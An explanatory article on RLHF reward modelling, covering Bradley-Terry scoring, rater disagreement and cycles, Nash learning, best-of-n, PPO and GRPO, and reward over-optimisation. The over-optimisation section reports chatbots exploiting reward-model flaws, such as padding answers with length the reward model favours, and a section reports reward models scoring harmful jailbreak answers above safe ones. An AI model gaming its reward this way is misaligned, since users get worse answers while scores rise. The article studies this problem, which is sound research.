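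A developer who compares two chatbots' average scores could easily be misled if the chatbots answered different prompts, because the difference may come entirely from the unknown constants. If both chatbots answer the same 1,000 prompts, the constants are the same for both and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-back pairs, by whether its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and by the behaviour of the chatbot trained on it.

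Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling them to A = 4, B = 2 and C = 0 would mean that A beats B 88% of the time, which contradicts the votes. So under the Bradley-Terry model, raters' choices determine the gaps between scores but not the zero point.

### Scoring a whole ranking at once

Raters often rank several answers, and Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, extends Bradley-Terry so that training can use the ranking whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the answers still available. For the order A, B, C,

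P(A, then B, then C) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C) × p_B / (p_B + p_C)

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their strengths are e² = 7.39, e = 2.72 and 1. The first fraction is 0.665 and the second is 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. The next most likely order is B, A, C, at 0.216, and the least likely is C, B, A, at 0.024. The three orders that place A before B add up to 0.731, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry prediction for that pair. The same Gumbel errors produce both Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry, and Lambert notes that Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two answers.

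Splitting the ranking into pairs and treating them as separate contests instead gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. This is lower because separate contests can produce cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. With these scores, cycles account for 12.7% of the probability in the pairwise calculation. Plackett-Luce also treats a ranking of nine answers as eight choices rather than 36 pairwise contests.

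This makes Plackett-Luce the tidier way to use rankings, and Lambert cites the early Starling chatbots as an example. But both methods estimate the same scores. If raters behave as the model assumes, both methods should find the same gaps between scores given enough data, so the choice between them matters less than the assumption they share.

### Learning from answers compared only once

Every pair of answers in the seasons example had 100 votes. Preference datasets usually have far fewer votes per pair, so Sun and colleagues ask why the Bradley-Terry model works for them at all.

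Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per score than Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare the answers of competing chatbots. The leaderboard gives each chatbot one score. The cited data contain more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, so estimating the scores is routine. In reward modelling, every answer to every prompt has its own score and is typically compared with another answer only once, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons.

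According to statistical theory, estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known methods need more. For 80,000 answers, N log N is about 900,000 (with natural logarithms, and ignoring a constant factor that the theory leaves unspecified). A dataset that used each answer once would have only 40,000 comparisons.

If each answer had its own independent score and appeared in only one pair, with one label, the best fit would be an infinite gap between the winner's score and the loser's. No comparison would connect one pair to another, and a new answer would have no score. In real datasets, some answers appear in several pairs and some pairs have several raters, but this still doesn't connect answers to different prompts.

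The solution is to score answers by their features instead of treating each one as a separate player. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting how a new sports team will perform before it has played any matches. An analyst can look at how teams with similar line-ups and funding have done. In 1973 the statistician A. Springall built this idea into the Bradley-Terry model by making each score a weighted sum of measured features, so the comparisons have to determine only the weights.

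A toy version with two features can reproduce the seasons scores. One feature is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The other is 1 if the answer gives an explanation and 0 if it doesn't. Correctness has a weight of 1, and explanation has a weight of 2.

| Answer | Correct | Explains | Weighted sum | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
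| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 from every answer's score doesn't change the predictions, and the results match the earlier scores exactly. A comparison of two correct answers about tides, only one of which includes an explanation, now provides evidence about the explanation's weight of 2. That evidence also changes the predictions for the seasons answers, even if nobody compares them again. With just two weights to find, 40,000 comparisons would be plenty, and the model could score an answer to a new prompt.

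Sharing features also spreads mistakes. In this example, raters have rewarded explanation twice as heavily as truth, so the fitted model will score a false explanation above a bare correct answer on every topic. You also can't tell from a single label which feature decided the comparison. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical question, where the preferred one is cautious and admits uncertainty, and the other is shorter and leaves out a critical warning. Only other comparisons can separate how much the rater valued caution from how much they valued brevity, and they can't if careful answers in the training data are nearly always long.

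A neural reward model replaces the two hand-picked features with the thousands of numbers in its hidden state, which nobody has labelled. The underlying language model learned to compute these numbers while training to predict text, so it could already represent what answers have in common before anyone ranked them. This helps explain why a reward model can be useful after seeing each answer so few times.

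### When the scores converge

Sun and colleagues also prove that learning from features can, in principle, recover the right scores. Their theorem concerns a neural network that turns an embedding, a list of numbers representing a prompt and its answer, into a score. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Across most of the range of possible answers, the differences between its scores also approach the true differences, so the scores are correct apart from an added constant. The true scores are those behind the raters' choices, not measures of how good the answers are.

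The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also needs several further conditions:

- The embedding is fixed in advance, and the true score depends on nothing outside it.
- The true score changes smoothly as the embedding changes.
- The network's parameters stay within set bounds and most of them are zero, while its size grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data.
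- Training gets close to the lowest loss that such a network could achieve.
- Few of the compared pairs are so lopsided that one answer almost always wins.

The last condition matters because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from near-certain results. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted probability changes the estimated gap by about 0.025 when the gap is around 1, but by about 0.75 when it is around 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that the answers being compared should be fairly close in value.

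The first condition is the hardest to accept. If the embedding of B doesn't encode whether its claim about the Earth's orbit is true, more comparisons can't teach the network to penalise the mistake. Developers also commonly retrain the whole language model along with the added layer, so the embeddings change during training and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Sun and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed in their experiments, which is closer to their theory than to common practice.

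Nor does the theorem promise that convergence will be fast. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, its limit on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, β measures how smooth the true score is, and α measures how rare lopsided pairs are. Take β = 2 and α = 1, the most favourable value of α that the theorem covers. With four dimensions, the exponent is −1/2, and halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. With 1,000 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.004, and halving it takes about 2²⁵¹ times as many. Reward models evidently learn something useful from tens of thousands of comparisons, so the limit must be far too pessimistic for them. Perhaps raters' preferences depend on only a few of the many directions in which embeddings can differ,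 but the theorem neither assumes this nor proves it.

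## What does the model learn when people disagree or contradict themselves?

The convergence theorem assumes that raters' choices come from one score per answer plus random error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) lists replacing pairwise preferences with scores as the first of two approximations on which RLHF relies. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for ordinary rater noise. The assumption fails when no set of scores fits the comparisons, either because preferences are circular or because different raters want different things. Training still produces a score for every answer in these cases, and the scores look no different from good ones.

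### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. To match this, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and all three answers have the same record, so they all get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is ln 2 = 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that could predict 70% for each pair would reach

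−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611

More data won't remove the difference of 0.082. Anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that raters had no preference among the three answers.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the three percentages can't total more than 200 if every rater is consistent. In the 70% example they total 210, so at least one rater in ten must have circular preferences of their own.

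Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reader might choose A over B because A is correct, B over C because B gives an explanation, and C over A because C is quicker to read.

Ordinary preference data makes it hard to tell how common cycles are. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain them but give no rate, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says only that they are quite possible. A full ranking can't contain a cycle, and separately judged pairs seldom share answers, so there are few sets of three answers in which every pair was judged separately. Even a cycle among three single judgements would be weak evidence, since three coin flips produce one a quarter of the time. A convincing measurement would need many votes on each of the three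 pairs.

Chatbots can also form a cycle, with each beating the next more often than not, even when their individual answers can be ranked consistently. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that amounts to three chatbots whose answers are numbers, with the higher number always winning. The first answers 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings. No single score per chatbot could describe these results, even though one score per answer would rank the answers correctly.

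### Most raters prefer A, but B scores higher

The scores can mislead even when there are no cycles. Suppose 55% of raters rank the seasons answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Every rater is consistent, and a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put B first, with about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C.

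| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model scores B above A in the first comparison, although most raters chose A. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B, which makes a false claim about the Earth's orbit.

This happens because the fit orders answers by their average win rate. A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, so B ranks higher. This method is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it on each ballot.

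The scores follow the Borda order, which ranks answers by how often they win, because the model's predicted win totals equal the actual totals. If one answer has a higher score than another, the model predicts that it will do better against every opponent. Its predicted total is therefore higher, so it must also have won more often. This argument requires every pair to be compared equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for unlimited data, with pairs drawn uniformly at random and each answer's score free to take any value. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly, so their scores follow the Borda order only approximately.

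B is a defensible winner. Every rater puts it first or second, while 45% put A last, and many people would call B the fairer compromise. A bigger problem is that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If developers had collected only comparisons of A with B, A would have scored higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Which answers end up in a set depends largely on what the chatbot happened to write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which treats chatbot training as a kind of election, counts the choice of candidate answers as part of "ballot design", along with the instructions to raters.

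Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. In the example, the 55% could make A come first by pretending to rank the answers A, C, B. The win rates would then be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users pressing the feedback buttons might have one.

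### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the criteria the rater was told to apply, and the rater's mood.

They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But an answer that includes it wins only 20% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model scores it lower.

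If people rated the value of each answer directly, their ratings would in principle reveal its average value, because strong feelings would produce extreme numbers. A comparison records only which answer a person ranked higher, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences would give more influence to whoever feels most strongly.

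Their experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

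| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two. On a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, the harmful answer's apparent helpfulness outweighed the harm. The test measured only how the models scored existing answers, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained on those scores would give harmful answers to such prompts.

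### What the fit recovers when no scores are right

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the comparisons instead of assuming that true scores exist. For any two answers that raters compared, the data imply a probability that one beats the other. These probabilities are the preference information in the comparisons, whatever process produced the choices. Pukdee and colleagues then ask when a set of scores can reproduce these probabilities.

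Scores can do so only if the odds in each comparison equal the ratio of the two answers' strengths. If you then multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, the strengths cancel and the product must be 1. In the 70% cycle, the product is (70/30)³, or 12.7. In the earlier example where the votes were 73, 73 and 80, it is 1.8, a difference from 1 that chance could explain with 100 votes per pair.

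The condition holds if the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate pools. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition may fail when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then closely related.

If no scores fit exactly, training looks for the ones that fit best. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss is the sum of a fixed part, which no model can reduce, and the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For the 70% cycle, the fixed part is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.082. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so collecting different comparisons from the same raters can produce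 different scores.

They checked this in a simulation with 16 possible answers. When the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the choices broke the model's assumption, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6. Part of that 6.6-point error would remain however many comparisons they added.

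### Why pairs can't reveal groups of raters

Raters may split evenly between two answers for different reasons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may always prefer A while half always prefer B, or everyone may see a tie that the form doesn't let them record. All three produce the same 50% split in anonymous data, and more labels of the same kind can't separate them. A developer therefore can't tell from these data whether raters fall into two camps, and so can't decide what to do about it.

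Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a related result about types of rater. Raheja and Pochhi credit it to "Qin et al.", but their reference leads to this paper. Suppose each rater scores answers by a weighted sum of features, and half the raters have the opposite weights to the other half. The second half then prefers B to A with the same probability that the first half prefers A to B. Every pair therefore splits 50 to 50, as it would if all the raters were indifferent between the two answers. If each rater makes only one comparison, the two groups can't be detected even with infinitely many raters.

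Asking people to pick their favourite of three answers can reveal that raters are split into opposing camps. Suppose half the raters score a long, a medium and a short answer 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Pairwise votes split evenly on all three pairs, as they would if every rater were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the long and short answers each get 44% of the votes and the medium answer gets 12%, whereas indifferent raters would give each answer a third.

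Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem behind this from economics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved it for models of consumer choice. One choice per rater is enough to recover how weights are distributed across the population, but only under these conditions:

- The number of raters is unlimited, and each chooses from at least three answers.
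- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The features vary enough from answer to answer, over a range that includes zero.
- The answers a rater sees don't depend on that rater's preferences.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are under an ordinary bell curve.

It's doubtful that a neural reward model meets the second condition. Its features change during training, and the proof doesn't cover more general scores.

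Pairwise comparisons can also work if each rater makes many of them and the developer records who made each one. But the number needed grows with the number of features, so every rater might have to make thousands of varied comparisons. Existing data may already help a little, because the InstructGPT rankings, for instance, contain the three-way choices that the theorem requires. Splitting the rankings into anonymous pairs discards that information, and so does fitting one score per answer to the whole ranking.

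Saravanan and colleagues propose a cheaper check, in which some raters judge the same pair twice and the developer compares how often they contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If people choose at random, both rates are 50%. If half always choose A and half always choose B, different raters still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. Letting raters abstain would also reveal ties. They tested this only on synthetic data, and they assume that someone's second judgement doesn't depend on the first. Real raters may remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look more consistent than they are.

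### Doing without a single score

The most radical alternative is a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first is preferred, without scoring either one. It can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because its prediction for A against C doesn't have to follow from the other two pairs. But without scores, developers can't simply train the chatbot to produce the highest-scoring answer.

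Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues analysed for language models, gives it a different aim. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each trying to write the answer that people prefer. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to diffusion models, a type of generator used mainly for images, writes the objective in a form equivalent to

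J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

The first player tries to maximise J and the second tries to minimise it. The two KL terms penalise each player for drifting from the original model, π_ref, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Without the penalties, the equilibrium chatbot wins at least half the time against any other, as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

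For the 70% cycle, the equilibrium is to answer A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a chatbot that always answers A, this mixture ties when it answers A, wins 30% of the time with B and wins 70% with C, so it wins 50% overall. For the mixed population, the equilibrium without penalties is to always answer A, because A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Nash learning therefore reverses the Bradley-Terry result, and the 45% who rank A last always get A. Nash learning is no more sensitive than Bradley-Terry to how strongly people feel.

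Nash learning also makes training more complicated. A reward model can score eight answers in eight runs, but comparing every pair takes 28 runs, each on two answers. The chatbot also needs an opponent that changes as it does, and simple training rules can leave the two circling the equilibrium without settling. Zhou and colleagues address this with a method that first estimates how each player is about to change, then uses that estimate to make the update. The preference model still learns from human choices, so if raters favor fluent but wrong answers, the equilibrium will favor them too.

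Another option is to train a separate chatbot for each group of raters. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, retrains each group's chatbot with raters' preferences weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. This requires a copy of the chatbot for every group, someone has to choose the number of groups, and the result can depend on the starting point. The method also assumes that people fall into distinct types, though Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

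The gains in the experiments were modest. In a simulation with two exactly opposed personalities and a third type, models trained on three-way choices reached 58% accuracy for each opposed group, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairwise choices and 53% and 51% for a single model for all groups. Models trained with the true group labels and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%. For the third group, the single model was more accurate (67%) than the models trained on pairwise choices (65%) or three-way choices (63%), but less accurate than the one trained with true labels (71%). A chatbot trained for one group also helps only if the developer knows which users belong to that group.

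Shirali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single chatbot serving everyone should aim for the average reward across types of user, and they find that this requires extra information about the raters. Chidambaram and colleagues instead combine the group models to limit the worst loss to any group. On simulated raters from four countries, the worst group's loss fell from 3.18 with a single model to 1.73 with the combined models.

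Siththaranjan and colleagues make a smaller change. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters' choices conflict, and they judge the answer by a score from the low end of that range. On the jailbreak test, the better of their two versions cut the rate at which the harmful answer scored higher from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Without the low-end score, the rate was 32.1%, so modelling the range alone didn't help. Using this method everywhere would penalise answers for being controversial, which is more appropriate for instructions for making weapons than for political argument.

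### Is the single score good enough?

A defender of Bradley-Terry can reply that a statistical model can be useful without being exactly right. The best theoretical support for that reply comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves. They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their average value if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if one further mild condition holds. The departures don't have to follow the Gumbel distribution, so the ranking can be right even when the model uses the wrong curve.

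In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the scores came as close to their target when the choices broke the Bradley-Terry assumption as when they followed it. But the researchers had designed the violation to leave the best-fitting scores unchanged, so the experiment couldn't show whether other violations would put answers in the wrong order. They also say it may be hard to test whether real preference data meet this condition. InstructGPT's success shows that a chatbot trained on Bradley-Terry scores can please its raters, but not how much a better model of their disagreements would have helped.

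The approximation probably works well for questions like the one about the seasons, where raters want much the same thing and differ mainly in what they notice. It is harder to defend for the Pell Grant example, where raters disagree mainly about answers that mention the grants. Departures from the average therefore don't follow the same distribution for every answer, and the scores rank the answers in the wrong order.

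## How do the scores retrain the chatbot?

Without retraining the chatbot, developers can have it write several answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. Retraining makes the chatbot more likely to produce a high-scoring answer when it writes only one. To compare the methods, suppose the chatbot currently responds to the seasons question with answer A (full and correct), B (fluent but false) or C (terse but true), with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, as before.

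### Keeping the best of several answers

In best-of-n, the chatbot draws n answers to the prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score. With n = 2, the user sees A unless neither answer is A. The probability of that is 0.8² = 0.64, so A's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The user sees C only if both answers are C, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. The remaining 0.39 is the probability of seeing B.

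B is false, but it has also become more common because it beats C, which made up half of the original answers. With ten draws, A's share reaches 89% and B's falls to 11%. Only the order of the scores matters here. The drawback is that ten draws require the chatbot to write ten times as much for every question, for as long as it is in use.

The KL divergence measures how far a method moves the chatbot's answers from the reference model's:

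KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and 0.14 for best-of-2 in this example. If no two draws ever had the same score, the divergence of best-of-n would be ln n − (n − 1)/n, regardless of which responses the reward model scored highest. That is 0.19 for two draws, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

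Rejection sampling makes the improvement permanent. Lambert divides it into generating answers, scoring them and fine-tuning. Developers draw several answers to each of many prompts, keep those with the highest scores, and train the chatbot to imitate them. (Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, also use the name for best-of-n itself.)

If the chatbot imitated the best-of-2 winners perfectly, it would give A 36% of the time in a single draw. A second round would produce A 59% of the time, B 35% and C 6%, the same as best-of-4 from the original chatbot. Real fine-tuning copies the winners less faithfully and also changes the answers to prompts that weren't in the set.

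The method needs only ordinary supervised training, but it discards information. The chatbot is never trained on the losing answers, and an answer that won by 2 points counts the same as one that won by 0.01.

### What reinforcement learning aims for

Reinforcement learning uses the size of every score, and it lowers the probability of poor answers directly. The usual aim, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out in this form, is to maximise

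average score of the chatbot's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the training prompts and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. With no penalty, the best policy would be to answer A every time. With β = 1, that policy scores 2 and pays a penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, leaving 0.39. This is worse than leaving the chatbot alone, which scores 0.7 on average and pays nothing.

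The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | exp(score) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
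| A | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

This policy has an average score of 1.35 and pays a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

To see why nothing does better, rearrange the formula to express the score as r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Put that into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second takes away something unless π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. (Read backwards, the same formula is the starting point for DPO.)

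Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the scores have more influence. With β = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. With β = 2, they are 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because dividing by Z cancels the constant. It therefore doesn't matter here that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Widening the gaps between scores does change the probabilities, even if the order of the scores stays the same.

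The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but developers stop long before the chatbot reaches it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with β = 0.05 in *RewardBench 2*. With that setting, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so on scores like these the ideal policy would almost always give answer A.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a chatbot has far too many. Instead, the chatbot writes a sample of answers, and the software subtracts a baseline from each answer's score to get its advantage. The software then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also subtracts the KL penalty from the score.

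Suppose ten draws produce two copies of A, three of B and five of C. Their average score is 0.7. Using this average as the baseline gives advantages of +1.3 for A, +0.3 for B and −0.7 for C. The first update therefore makes the false answer B more likely, even though the reward model ranks A above it. Ignoring the penalty, training makes B less likely only once the average score exceeds 1.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the chatbot's score and uses the prediction as the baseline. PPO also keeps the chatbot close to its recent version, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to the original. Once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the chatbot wrote the answer, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective.

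Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the second network. The chatbot writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. The standard version then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A group of A, B and C gets advantages of +1, 0 and −1, and would get the same advantages if the scores were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

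That is a problem if small gaps are mostly noise. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, point out that a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1. They tested both versions while training their chatbot to search the web, where a language model graded the answers somewhat inconsistently. The version without the division did better on held-out questions at every matched check, with pass rates of 55.8% to 64.8%, against 49.7% to 58.7% for the version with it.

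### When higher scores mean worse answers

All these methods push towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. In their experiment with a gold reward model in place of human raters, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe how the gold score changes as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence:

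best-of-n: change in gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: change in gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws, so a developer who picks the best of 16 faces little risk of over-optimisation.

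The curves describe the data and have no theory behind them. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it is probably wrong near that point. But they chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error explains part of the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, only half of any apparent improvement is real. Quality still rises, though, so this kind of noise can't make it fall. Quality can fall only when the chatbot's answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, and the old patterns stop holding. If longer explanations of the seasons usually won their comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when a fourth paragraph doesn't help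 the reader. Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots write very long answers in other experiments, even when a short one would have been better.

As reward models grew, b shrank smoothly and, for reinforcement learning, a hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

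The size of the chatbot mattered less than one might expect. One with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and so gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

They found that the KL penalty, though standard practice, had no benefit over stopping training earlier. Whatever the size of the penalty, the gold score depended on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be applied to the other.

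### What later work has changed

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. The same rise and fall has since appeared elsewhere, including in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits chatbots trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

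Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues have now proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable improvement grows in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of n randomly drawn answers lies at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. Limiting the KL divergence to K imposes a similar ceiling of √(2K), and the two ceilings roughly match when K is about ln M. Allowing much more divergence than that gains nothing and risks over-optimisation, while allowing less wastes data.

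The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √(ln M) rises by only 40%. When the gold reward model always labelled the better answer as the winner, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score reached. When they added realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95%, and plain ln M did just as well. They selected or reweighted stored answers rather than retraining a chatbot. It is still unknown whether the rule holds for human raters.

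### How accurate does a reward model have to be?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the better answer in a test set. One such test, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87.

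A reward model's benchmark score predicts results much less well for PPO than for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poorer results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced chatbots of similar quality. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and the results levelled off at around 60, close to what DPO achieved with the same preference data. One plausible reason is that a PPO update averages over many answers, so scattered mistakes partly cancel. In best-of-n, a single misjudged answer can go straight to the user. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline.

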